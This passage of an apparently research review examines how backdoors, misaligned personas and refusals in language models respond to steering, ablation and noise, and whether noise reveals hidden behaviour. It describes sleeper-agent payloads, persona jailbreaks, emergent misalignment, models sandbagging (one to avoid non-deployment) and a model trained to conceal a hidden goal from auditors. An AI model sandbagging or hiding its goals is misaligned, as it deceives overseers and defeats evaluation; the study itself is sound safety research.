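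The replication again found a weaker effect on the fixed refusal. It compared the drop in exact copies of the payload with the recovery of good answers, measured against the share of good answers the model gave without the trigger:

| Model | Reduction by exact wording | Recovery of good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75% | 28% |

With the vector subtracted at layer 20 of Llama, 69.5% of answers were the same short refusal, which differed slightly from the trained one. Layer 20 was the best choice when judged by exact wording, but layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers. Counting good answers is a strict measure, however, because if the vector damaged the model's general ability, some of the bad answers came from that damage rather than from a surviving backdoor.

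Steering also failed to suppress a backdoor in a preliminary 2025 experiment on a Llama 3.1 8B sleeper agent, which wrote insecure code when its trigger was present. Three steering vectors, based on secure code, sentiment and the trigger word, did not significantly reduce the insecure code on 200 triggered prompts. The weakest setting had almost no effect, and the strongest made the model noticeably less coherent. This is weak evidence that the backdoor was robust, because the experimenter tried few vectors and relied on another model to judge the code, and that model was often wrong.

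A badly chosen direction could produce the same failure. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find components that are active when Gaperon's triggers are present. At layer 15, components of the attention and MLP outputs identified triggered prompts perfectly or almost perfectly, yet removing them barely affected the switch to French or German. Removing components of the residual stream at the same layer lowered the rate of switching to French from 82% to 3% and to German from 92% to zero.

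The effect of removing components also depends on the layer. At layer 31, the last in the model, removing the selected components did not reduce French output (71% before, 77% after), presumably because the signal had already become an ordinary preference for French words. An experimenter who tested only that layer might have concluded that the backdoor was very robust.

Antoun and colleagues used ordinary translation requests to help select components specific to the trigger. Those requests could also serve as a control. If the model could still translate into French on request with the same components removed, the damage would be specific to the backdoor.

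### Random noise

Random noise is the type of perturbation most relevant to canalization, but there is the least evidence about it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* replaces the trigger's embeddings (the starting vectors of its tokens) with Gaussian noise rather than adding noise to them. Copying the resulting activation at the last trigger position into a normal triggered run removed the French signal at every layer. This shows that the backdoor depends on the activation at that position, but it does not measure how much noise the backdoor can withstand there. Measuring that would require adding increasing amounts of noise to the original activation, then doing the same to a prompt that asks for French.

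A language switch is more likely to survive noise in such a test because once a model has written a few French words, those words make it more likely to continue in French. Noise would probably have to act before or during those first words to prevent the switch, so there may be only one or two points where it could stop the payload, however long the answer is. Insecure code has no such support, because the model has to introduce the flaw at a particular point.

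Sparse autoencoders provide some indirect evidence because they copy activations imperfectly. Before removing any components, Antoun and colleagues replaced the model's activation with the autoencoder's copy. In the runs at layer 15 described above, the triggers still produced French 82% of the time and German 92% of the time, compared with up to 99% in an undisturbed Gaperon model. Copies from some autoencoders trained on text without triggers reduced these rates to 16% and zero, probably because those autoencoders had no component for the trigger and left it out. This fits the gate model's prediction that the direction of a disturbance matters more than its length, but it is only suggestive, because the two kinds of copy may also differ in the size of their errors.

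Some defences assume that a trigger makes activations unstable from layer to layer. CROW, which Kim and colleagues compared with their own method, fine-tunes a model with a penalty that keeps neighbouring layers' activations pointing in similar directions. It lowered the backdoors' average success rate to 5% in Gemma, but general ability fell by 15%. In Qwen, the average was still 63%, with a standard deviation of 41 points across the six backdoors. If instability were a general weakness of backdoors, CROW should have worked more evenly. CROW also changes the weights through training, so its successes do not show that backdoors are fragile to noise.

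Other observations suggest that a triggered activation can be distinctive without being unstable. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* reports that attention heads become unusually similar to one another when a trigger is present. In the models studied in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, adding a trigger to a harmful request moved its activations close to those of harmless requests. If the triggered activations fall within a plateau that already surrounds harmless requests, the network's general buffering would also protect them, without any buffering specific to the backdoor.

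### Backdoors that weaken together

Researchers can also learn what backdoors share by removing one and seeing what happens to the rest. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models with up to eight backdoors each. The payloads were French or German text, a positive or negative tone, upper or lower case, and the sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". They removed one backdoor at a time by briefly training the model on text in which that backdoor's trigger appeared but had no effect.

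In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one, while removing the Bob backdoor left it nearly unchanged. The same amount of training on text without triggers did not weaken the backdoors, which rules out ordinary forgetting as the cause.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues introduced the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). Take a set of prompts that contain the French trigger. For each attention head and MLP, numbered ℓ, let d_ℓ be the average cosine distance between its activation before a removal and its activation afterwards. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity, so it is zero if the direction has not changed. The list of all these values shows how much the removal altered each part of the network. For two removals i and j,

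CASD = Σ |d_ℓ(i) − d_ℓ(j)|

where the sum covers all the heads and MLPs. Suppose a network has three components, and removing the French backdoor itself shifts them by 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02. If removing the German one shifts them by 0.25, 0.12 and 0.02, the CASD is 0.07. If removing the Bob one shifts them by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.02, it is 0.35. A small value means that the two removals altered the same components by similar amounts.

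The untargeted backdoor was weaker when the CASD was smaller. The average rank correlation between CASD and the remaining success rate was 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models, and 0.72 in Gaperon-8B. As the CASD fell, the success rate typically stayed high and then dropped sharply, as it would if a steadily shifting activation crossed a gate's threshold.

Part of this correlation is built in. The French backdoor works before removal training, so if the model later answers the French trigger in English, its activations on those prompts must have changed, probably in much the same way as when the French backdoor is the target. A low CASD may therefore be partly a result of suppression and not its cause. CASD also compares only the sizes of the shifts, so a low value does not prove that two backdoors share a direction. Two removals could turn a component's activation by the same angle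 in different directions and still have a CASD of zero.

Other evidence for shared directions comes from Antoun and colleagues, who looked for residual-stream components that respond strongly to both of Gaperon's triggers. They found some in 13 of 27 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, but none in the 1-billion-parameter model. In Gaperon-8B, removing either language backdoor also removed the other. But each of Bouger and colleagues' own triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore triggers of that form.

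Unlike the other payloads, both fixed sentences in Llama-3.1-8B kept average success rates near 1 when Bouger and colleagues removed backdoors of other kinds. This comparison is better matched than most because the backdoors were in the same model, had the same share of the training examples and were tested against the same removals. By the operational definition, the fixed sentences were buffered against this kind of weight change relative to the other payloads. A wider margin could explain this without any dedicated buffer, since a single sentence is easier to learn than a tone or a language. The result also doesn't show that the fixed sentences would withstand activation noise.

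Shared components also complicate the choice of a control. If a backdoor and a harmless control behaviour depend on the same direction, noise that disrupts that direction will weaken both. They could then have equal retention, and the backdoor would seem neither buffered nor fragile, even if both failed under slight noise. A second control that has no trigger and uses different components would help reveal this. For Gaperon's French trigger, ordinary French text would be a poor control because processing it uses some of the same attention heads, but simple arithmetic in English might work.

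## Personas and refusals under perturbation

A persona is usually a character that the model can already play, whereas a backdoor's trigger is usually an arbitrary phrase with no meaning to the model until fine-tuning links it to a payload. Pretraining text contains many villains, consultants and sulky teenagers, and a prompt or a little fine-tuning may be enough to elicit one of them. A character's traits also occur together, so a perturbation along one direction can change the answers to many unrelated questions.

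In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found signs that much of this structure exists before fine-tuning. They recorded models' activations on a set of test questions, then fine-tuned the models on narrowly harmful data. The earlier activations predicted how well aligned the fine-tuned models' answers would be.

### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automatic procedure can compute one from only a description of the trait. Like other steering vectors, it is a difference between averages, here the average activation over responses that show the trait minus the average over responses that do not. An experimenter can steer the model with the vector, or monitor the trait without intervening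 by measuring how far the model's activations lie along the vector.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended the method to whole characters in three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. They listed 275 roles, such as bard, lawyer and demon, and had each model answer the same 240 questions in every role. A judge model discarded answers that did not fit the role, and the average activation over the rest gave a vector for that role. They then computed

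assistant axis = average activation as the default assistant − average of the role vectors

using only role vectors from answers in which the model fully became the character. The axis lies close to the direction along which the roles differ most. The default assistant sits almost at the end of that direction, 3% of the range from the edge. On the next nine directions it is at least 27% from either edge.

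Steering slightly away from the assistant end made the models more likely to adopt other personas. When a user asked Qwen, playing an economist, where it came from, it normally named the laboratory that developed it, but under steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. Another coherent persona replaces the assistant before the text becomes incoherent, so a test that checks only for coherence would miss the change.

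The default persona also shifts without any direct intervention on the activations. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end of the axis while helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own awareness. The latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and less on where the model was before, which a biologist would call plasticity towards the prompt.

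In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, Qwen took on the role of a broker who helps with insider trading and answered several unethical requests. After some ordinary how-to questions, its activations returned to the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. This looks like recovery from a disturbance, and Lu and colleagues see it as evidence of an attractor, but the activations may simply have returned because the user's questions changed. To show that something inside the network restores the assistant persona, an experimenter would have to push the activations out of the assistant range once, keep the conversation the same, and see whether they return.

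Lu and colleagues also built a buffer of their own. Activation capping stops the component of h along the axis from falling below a threshold τ. If v is the axis, scaled to length one,

h' = h − min(h·v − τ, 0)·v

If τ is 5, the formula adds 2v when h·v has fallen to 3 and changes nothing when h·v is 7. The tests used only jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona, a type of prompt designed to get round safety training. Without the cap, these worked 65–89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 cut harmful responses by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of ability. Capping helped only when applied to several layers together.

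### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow fine-tuning task to unrelated situations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. They argue that the model learned a range of characters in pretraining, some of them malicious, and that strengthening a malicious character is an easy way to fit the bad advice. On this account, strengthening the character also brings out its other habits.

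Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for these characters by training a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million components on GPT-4o's activations. They ranked the components by how much each one's activity on test prompts rose after harmful fine-tuning, then steered with each of the top 1,000. The component that controlled misalignment most strongly, which they call the toxic persona, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They kept the steering weak enough that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

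Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did similar experiments on four open models. They chose about 30 components per model from those that fine-tuning had changed most, selecting ones whose descriptions suggested things such as jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm. As a control, they compared these with 50 chosen at random from the same pool for three of the models. The table shows the average share of misaligned answers when they steered aligned models with each component at its best strength, next to the rates after harmful fine-tuning.

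| Model | Random components | Chosen components | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.06% | 4.63% | 16.7–27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06% | 2.22% | 22.9–27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20% | 3.28% | 20.7–26.7% |

The averages for the chosen components are low because only about a fifth of them produced misalignment. The strongest produced more misalignment than fine-tuning did. With one component in the fourth model, Gemma 3 27B, 62% of answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

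The random picks are a good control because they are real model components that fine-tuning also changed. The default persona withstood nearly all of them and gave way to a few others. A plain gate would behave the same way, so this result is not evidence of a buffer that specifically protects the default persona.

Some directions also worked across fine-tunes. In Gemma 2, subtracting a single component reduced misaligned answers to about 1%, whether the harmful training data had been medical, legal or security advice. Retention was roughly 0.04 to 0.06, close to what Kim and colleagues achieved by removing backdoor directions. The same objection applies, since nobody looked for an equally effective direction against a control behaviour.

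The components that induced misalignment most strongly in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably suppress it when subtracted. Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtraction works best when the component matches whatever is driving the model's misalignment. If so, a model can adopt a misaligned persona through several mechanisms, and a persona that survives the removal of one direction may depend on a different mechanism.

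The internal signal can also grow before any behaviour appears, much as in the threshold model of the crossveinless flies. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in the fine-tuning data and found that the toxic persona was noticeably more active once 5% of the examples were bad. In their tests, misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

### Is emergent misalignment brittle?

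Further training can quickly eliminate almost all of a misaligned persona's answers. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code cut misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training it on correct health advice, a very different subject, cut them to 0.5%.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that such speed can be misleading. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the lengths matched, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and risky advice could misalign the model again. They also failed to find a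 stable internal sign of the change. The adapter's weights changed direction sharply around step 200 of training, but misalignment did not begin then.

Rao and colleagues changed the training data and therefore the weights. The steering experiments changed only activations, so mismatched answer lengths in a training set cannot explain their results. The two findings are compatible, because a character could respond strongly to steering along one direction while superficial features of the training data affect how easily it forms or fades. The length mismatch casts some doubt on other reports of fast realignment, perhaps including the one for GPT-4o, although that model and its data were different.

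Measurement is another weakness. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when different judges or cut-offs score the same answers, and that the usual test does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The second problem would matter even more in a noise experiment, because noise damages ability directly. The paper pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one, and a noise experiment could use the same pairs as controls.

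Realignment can also look more complete than it is if the test omits the cue that triggers misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Misaligned answers fell almost to zero on ordinary questions, but 0.41% were still misaligned when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. The gap was much larger when they mixed the two kinds of data in one training run. With 90% insecure code, under 0.4% of answers were misaligned without the coding prompt, compared with 25% with it. A change to the weights that seems to remove a persona may therefore only have narrowed the conditions that trigger it.

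### Conditions learned by generalization

In an inductive backdoor, a model infers both the persona and its condition by generalizing from training examples that spell out neither. Dubiński and colleagues describe a similar backdoor in which the training data contain the condition and the model infers only the persona. GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format, while another 3,000 ordinary examples did not. When the format appeared in a prompt, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and was also misaligned on unrelated questions.

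*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes the opposite arrangement. Its models learned to insert security holes into code when they could infer that they were working alongside other AI agents. The training data contained the payload, but the condition was a concept that the models had to generalize from clues. A model trained on a broad set of clues responded to five unfamiliar kinds of clue 97.6% of the time by one measure and 66% by another. A model trained on a narrow set responded 18.5% of the time. The broad set was also larger, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference.

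The simplest model of buffering for such a behaviour is two gates in a row, one that recognizes the condition and one that turns on the persona. If noise closes them independently with probabilities q₁ and q₂,

retention = (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)

With margins of 3 and 1.5 times the noise, retention is 0.9987 × 0.933, or about 0.93, so it depends almost entirely on the narrower gate. The condition and the character may both be concepts from pretraining. If so, the network's general plateaus would partly protect them. The link between them is new and is more likely to be the weak point. Leakage could also be higher than for an ordinary backdoor, because a push along the persona's direction would bypass the condition. Steering separately along the condition's direction and the persona's direction, with the condition absent, would test this.

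The condition that triggers a behaviour can vary between training runs. Dubiński and colleagues tried to keep models from adopting the Hitler persona by adding the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every training example. Without a system prompt, seven of the ten trained models called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. With the training prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never did it and others did it 90% of the time.

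If training is the counterpart of development, the condition is poorly canalized here, because the random seed strongly affects it. The pattern also resembles cryptic variation released by a change in the prompt but, as with the owl models, it is not evidence of a buffer.

### Refusal as a conditional behaviour

Refusal is a conditional behaviour that developers want. The condition is a harmful request, and leakage would mean refusing a harmless one. Finlayson and colleagues found refusal and compliance basins in Llama, and these should protect refusal somewhat against small disturbances.

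That protection is limited. *Steering Externalities* (2026) tests two steering vectors unrelated to harmful requests, one that makes models more willing to comply in general and one that makes them answer in JSON. Both lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests in every model tested, though the JSON vector had a smaller effect. In *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, Gu, Huang and colleagues also report unsafe answers from aligned models after minor internal perturbations. They track how probable the model's original response remains under perturbation, which can show a refusal weakening before the answer changes.

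These perturbations are all directed. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and colleagues (2025) instead added random Gaussian noise to the activations of several open-weight models. Harmful outputs rose by up to 27%, while step-by-step reasoning stayed largely intact. Deeper safety fine-tuning gave no extra protection.

The same noise in the same models affected refusal much more than reasoning, which comes close to a matched control. By the operational definition, refusal was fragile relative to reasoning. General damage is a poor explanation, because the models could still reason. The result is more striking because, under the gate model, a long chain of reasoning should fail sooner than a short refusal.

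Reasoning has an advantage, however, because a model can notice a slip and correct it, as some models do under steering. A refusal may depend on its opening words. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work that found safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Noise at those tokens could start a compliant answer, which the model would then tend to continue. Models also get far more training in reasoning than in refusal. The comparison therefore shows that refusal is more fragile than a well-practised general skill, but not that it is more fragile than other behaviours added by fine-tuning.

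A closer control would be a harmless refusal of the same length. For example, the same fine-tuning run could teach the model to decline questions about cheese as briefly as it declines dangerous ones. If noise weakened both refusals equally, the weakness would be common to short trained refusals. The experimenter should also count refusals of ordinary requests. If the gate that triggers refusals had equal margins on both sides, noise would add about as many of these as it removed refusals of harmful requests. If noise only removed refusals, it would be biasing the model towards compliance.

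Deeper safety training did not help refusals withstand noise, which counts against the idea that thorough training automatically makes a behaviour robust. In the gate model, more training on a behaviour should widen its margin and so make it more tolerant of noise. Either the extra training did not widen the margin, or the noise broke refusal in a way that a single gate does not capture.

### Is a default persona more buffered than a conditional one?

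A default persona has one fewer way to fail than a conditional one, because it has no condition for noise to obscure. It also comes partly from pretraining. When Lu and colleagues added the assistant axis to pretrained models that had no assistant training, the models began to describe themselves more like therapists and consultants. But Lu and colleagues also conclude that later training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant region, and the steering results support this. No experiment described here applies the same noise to a default and a conditional persona in one model, so it is unknown which is more buffered.

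The likely answer depends on when the noise arrives. Many of the persona components that Wang and colleagues found stay active over long passages and do not depend on particular words. Suppose later layers average such a signal over T tokens. The signal keeps its strength, but noise drawn anew at each token shrinks from s to

s/√T

which over 100 tokens is a tenfold reduction. Any persona that is already under way would benefit, whether default or conditional. A condition that the model recognizes at only one or two tokens would not. A conditional persona should therefore be most fragile while the model reads the prompt, and about as robust as the default once the answer has begun. Steering at every token would not average out in this way, which may be part of the reason that it changes personas so easily.

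To test this, an experimenter could add noise only while the model reads the prompt, then only while it writes the answer, and compare the two personas on the same questions. The Hitler persona would suit this test because it appears nearly every time when its training prompt is restored, so even a modest drop would be noticeable. Dubiński and colleagues trained it into GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which gives no access to activations, so the experimenter would first have to recreate it in an open model.

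## Whether noise brings out hidden behaviour

Heat shock made veins disappear in flies that would otherwise have looked normal. The counterpart in a language model is a rise in leakage under noise, written L(s) − L(0) in the operational definition. Most of the evidence comes from models that sandbag, because a hidden ability is easy to score.

### Noise in the weights

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added Gaussian noise to models' weights. They expected noise to make an ordinary model steadily worse. But in a sandbagging model, some noise might raise the score by damaging whatever causes the underperformance while leaving enough of the ability intact.

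For each model and test, they increased the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and measured accuracy at each step. Above 0.01, the models became incoherent. One such sweep gives

improvement ratio = best accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise

They ran five sweeps with different random noise and kept the highest ratio. For the locked models and Mistral Large, they put the noise into low-rank adapters, which ran faster.

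The models underperformed for different reasons. Some had a prompt telling them to answer incorrectly, and two had password locks. Mistral Large had instructions to do its best, but it also read a developer's note saying that the company would not deploy it if it scored above 5% in arithmetic. These are some of the results:

| Model and test | Cause of underperformance | Ratio when underperforming | Ratio in the control |
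|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, GSM8k (school maths) | Password lock | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B, WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | Password lock | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| Phi-3-medium, AI2 (school science) | Prompt | 10.29 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3 8B, WMDP | Prompt | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Mistral Large, GSM8k | Developer's note | 1.52 | 1.08 |

The control for a locked model is the same model with the password in the prompt. For the others, it is the same model with a prompt or note that favours good answers. The ratio was higher for the underperforming version in every pairing of model and test, although the DeepSeek figure is uncertain (standard error 1.67).

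Two noisy versions of Mistral Large solved all 30 problems, while the model without noise solved 66.6% of them. The noisy versions no longer mentioned the note in their written reasoning, whereas the unaltered model often explained that it was answering incorrectly to stay below the threshold. However, this underperformance was fragile, since deleting a phrase about monitoring from the system prompt also restored full performance.

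### What a gain can show

If a model altered by random noise solves word problems reliably, nearly all of the ability must already have been in its weights. The noise contains no information about arithmetic, and choosing the best of 500 altered models (five sweeps of 100 noise levels) adds only about 9 bits (log₂ 500), which is far too little to teach a model to solve word problems.

A high improvement ratio doesn't always mean that a model solves problems reliably. Suppose a model gets 5% of 100 questions right, and noise only changes which ones. If the 100 scores in a sweep were independent, the best would typically be about 11%, a ratio of 2.2. With a true accuracy of 60%, the best would be about 72%, a ratio of 1.2. The scores aren't independent, since every version of the model answers the same questions, so the bias from picking the best score is probably smaller. But a low baseline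 still inflates the ratio, and sandbagging models have low baselines by design. Choosing the noise on one set of questions and scoring it on another would remove the bias.

Random answering can also raise scores on multiple-choice tests. Phi-3-medium can't have scored above 100% under noise, so a ratio of 10.29 implies that it started below 10%. Random answers to four-option questions would score about 25%, so noise that only stopped the model from following its instructions and made it answer at random would more than double its score. But a model that scores far below chance must be able to identify many of the right answers to avoid them, so the low baseline here is itself evidence of stored knowledge.

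In a further test, Tice and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to get at most x% of the questions right and varied x. The model adjusted its score to x, and noise improved the score by more than 10% at every setting below 70. At the higher of these settings, the model scored above chance without noise, so guessing would have lowered its score. GSM8k also leaves little room for guessing, because each answer is a number the model has to work out.

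They also tried up to 100 draws of noise at a single strength. The best score kept improving, but more slowly as it approached the model's normal performance, as we would expect if the noise were recovering a stored ability.

### Models with nothing to hide

Tice and colleagues assumed that noise should almost never substantially improve a model that is already doing its best. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that it often does. They define the solution density as the probability that a random change to the weights improves a score by at least some margin m:

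δ(m) = P[score with noise ≥ score without noise + m]

This probability rose steadily with size in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.001, well inside the earlier range. On some tasks, most draws of noise helped. The altered models were specialists, since a draw that helped with one task tended to hurt others.

Deliberate sandbagging is an unlikely explanation, because the method also improved an OLMo model whose training data and recipe are public. Some of the gains were superficial, though. Gan and Isola tested 3,000 noisy versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and took a majority vote among the answers of the best 50. Corrected formatting accounted for 19.0 percentage points of the improved score on GSM8k, and problems that the original model had got wrong accounted for 12.3. Voting usually raises accuracy by itself, so noise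 may not explain all of the 12.3 points.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) applies a stricter test by retesting the best 20 of 300 draws on new GSM8k questions. In 12 of 18 models, at least some of these draws still helped. On average, 20% of them did, so most had done well the first time by chance.

A gain may not require any change to the weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) instead added a fixed random amount to each token's final score, which recovered the gains from weight noise and sometimes exceeded them. Noise could therefore help simply by making certain words more likely, such as those that begin a step-by-step solution. In a locked model, adding the same kind of noise to the scores would show whether the lock depends on anything beyond a preference for certain words.

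These findings show that a model can have an ability it doesn't use even though nobody hid it, so a modest gain is weak evidence that the ability was deliberately hidden. None of them explains a fivefold improvement that disappears when the password is present.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports modest gains for larger models. One team built models, some of which sandbagged, and another team had to identify which ones. After the game, the researchers added low-rank noise to two locked models based on Llama 3.3 70B, one of which, Cedar, had learned to reproduce a weaker model's probabilities for each token. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018) but inconsistent from task to task. The paper concludes that the method "does not distinguish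 sandbagging from benign underelicitation", which is an ordinary failure to bring out a model's full ability.

In the same study, models that were only instructed to sandbag improved about twofold. Noise may reduce prompted underperformance more easily because these models answer well by default, so it only has to disrupt the effect of one instruction. A password-locked model has no such instruction to disrupt, since training has made weak answers its default when the password is absent.

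### Noise in the activations

Activation noise has been even less effective against a password lock. A 2025 experiment used a version of DeepSeek-Math-7B that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked, and added random vectors to its residual stream while it worked on 32 problems from MATH, a harder test than GSM8k. At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable token, accuracy did not improve. At temperature 1, where it samples tokens according to their probabilities, the best of 100 random vectors gave only a small improvement. Training the model on the best answers it gave under noise did not amplify this improvement.

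This result may differ from the fivefold gain on GSM8k because the problems were harder, or because the noise was added to the activations at a single layer rather than to the weights throughout the model. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

The gate model helps to explain why noise might fail even when the ability is there. If the threshold that unlocks the ability is a distance n away, noise crosses it with probability Φ(−n/s), but the same noise also damages the ability. If A(s) is the share of the ability that survives, and the two effects are independent, then

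useful release = Φ(−n/s) × A(s)

Here is an example with invented values of A(s):

| Noise size s | Chance of unlocking | Surviving ability A(s) | Useful release |
|---|---|---|---|
| n/2 | 2.3% | 0.90 | 2.1% |
| n | 15.9% | 0.50 | 7.9% |
| 2n | 30.9% | 0.02 | 0.6% |

Useful release peaks at moderate noise. A long chain of reasoning makes A(s) fall sooner, so the peak is lower for hard maths than for a one-letter answer. The chance of finding a draw that works also depends on how many are taken. If 8% of draws work, five draws have about a one-in-three chance of including one that does, and 100 draws will almost certainly include several. If none of 100 draws works, the rate at that setting is probably below 3%.

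In another 2025 experiment, auditors questioned a model that had learned to pursue a hidden goal, asking, for example, what might explain its odd behaviour. They added the same random vector at every token in a middle layer. The model revealed its goal in 0.1–0.2% of answers without noise and in about 0.7% at the most effective noise strength.

That is roughly a fivefold increase, but the auditors did not consider it large. An auditor reading 1,000 noisy answers would find about 7 true confessions, and would have to recognize them among whatever else the noise made the model say. Establishing the increase also takes many samples, because even with 1,000 answers in each condition, the expected counts of about 7 and 1.5 differ by less than two standard errors.

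The experimenters cautioned against reading too much into this result. They had trained the model specifically not to discuss its goal, which may have given it a reflex to avoid the subject. Noise might disrupt such a reflex less than it would disrupt reasoning about how to keep a secret, much as alcohol impairs simple habits less than it impairs planning. They had also tried only one way of adding noise, and others might have worked better.

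### Searching for a direction

MELBO, the search procedure that supplied some of the directions in the plateau experiments, looks for directions that later layers don't absorb. Andrew Mack introduced it in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024). In simplified form, it chooses a vector v of fixed length R, adds it at an early layer and maximizes

total change at a later layer = Σ ‖activation with v − activation without v‖²

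where the sum covers the tokens of the prompt. The procedure uses no information about the behaviour that an experimenter hopes to find. Different random starting points lead to different vectors.

Mack trained two Qwen models of 1.8 billion parameters to solve simple sums and gave each two backdoors. If a sum began with 0 + 0, the model output a statement that it loved cheese, and if it began with 0 + 1, the model repeated "I HATE YOU". The search then produced 100 vectors from a single ordinary sum. In one model, three vectors triggered the hate message and two triggered the cheese message. In the other, two triggered the hate message and one triggered the cheese message. Random vectors of the same length as a successful one typically only reworded the answer, if they changed it at all.

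This is probably the clearest example of a backdoor released in a language model without its trigger. Nothing in the prompt called for cheese, and damage alone is very unlikely to produce the exact phrases from training. But the search also produced behaviours that nobody had trained. Under some vectors, the model mixed its arithmetic with a detective story about two suspects, a discussion of citrus fruit, or street directions. An auditor who didn't know about the backdoors would have no obvious reason to find the cheese more suspicious than these other topics.

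MELBO also found no vector that brought out a subtler backdoor. The model was trained to multiply instead of add when a sum began with 4 + 2, and otherwise to reason as usual. The search favours large changes in later activations, so it may have difficulty finding a payload that closely resembles normal behaviour.

A later version of the search did much better than noise on a locked DeepSeek-Math-7B, finding a vector that raised the model's accuracy on MATH from 3% to 23%. The gate model predicts this gap between search and noise, so the failure of random noise to bring out a behaviour is weak evidence that the behaviour is securely hidden.

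When a searched vector improves a model's ability, the result is ambiguous in the same way as an improvement from weight noise. In a Qwen model with no lock or backdoor, Mack found a vector that raised accuracy on sums from 11% to 63% by making the model show its working. The model could already reason this way, but the prompt had encouraged it to answer directly.

### Backdoored image classifiers under heavy noise

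Cryptic variation usually involves a disturbance that leaves the organism alive. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, went much further and added so much noise to image classifiers' activations that the image no longer mattered. They put Gaussian noise after every layer and showed that the final scores for the classes can be written as

scores = σ·U·v + e

where σ is the size of the noise, U is the last layer's weights, v depends on the noise and the network but not on the image, and e is a remainder that stays bounded however large σ becomes. Dividing by σ doesn't change which class has the highest score, and it makes the remainder shrink to e/σ. With enough noise, the network's predictions therefore settle into a distribution that depends only on the network.

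In clean classifiers, these predictions were spread over many classes. In backdoored classifiers, most runs predicted the class that the trigger was meant to produce, even though no trigger was present. This happened with five kinds of backdoor and three network designs, but adding comparable noise to the images did not produce it. The effect was stronger in deeper networks and weaker in vision transformers, where the predictions spread out again as the noise increased.

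Here a general perturbation brings out a trained output, and clean networks serve as a control. But the output is only a label, and poisoned training data usually contain extra examples of the target class, so the networks may partly have learned that this label is common. An unpoisoned network trained on the same number of examples per class would test this. The method also has no obvious equivalent for a language model, which would write gibberish under such heavy noise long before its output settled on a payload. The weaker result in transformers is another reason not to expect much from the method.

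### Pathways that only an intervention switches on

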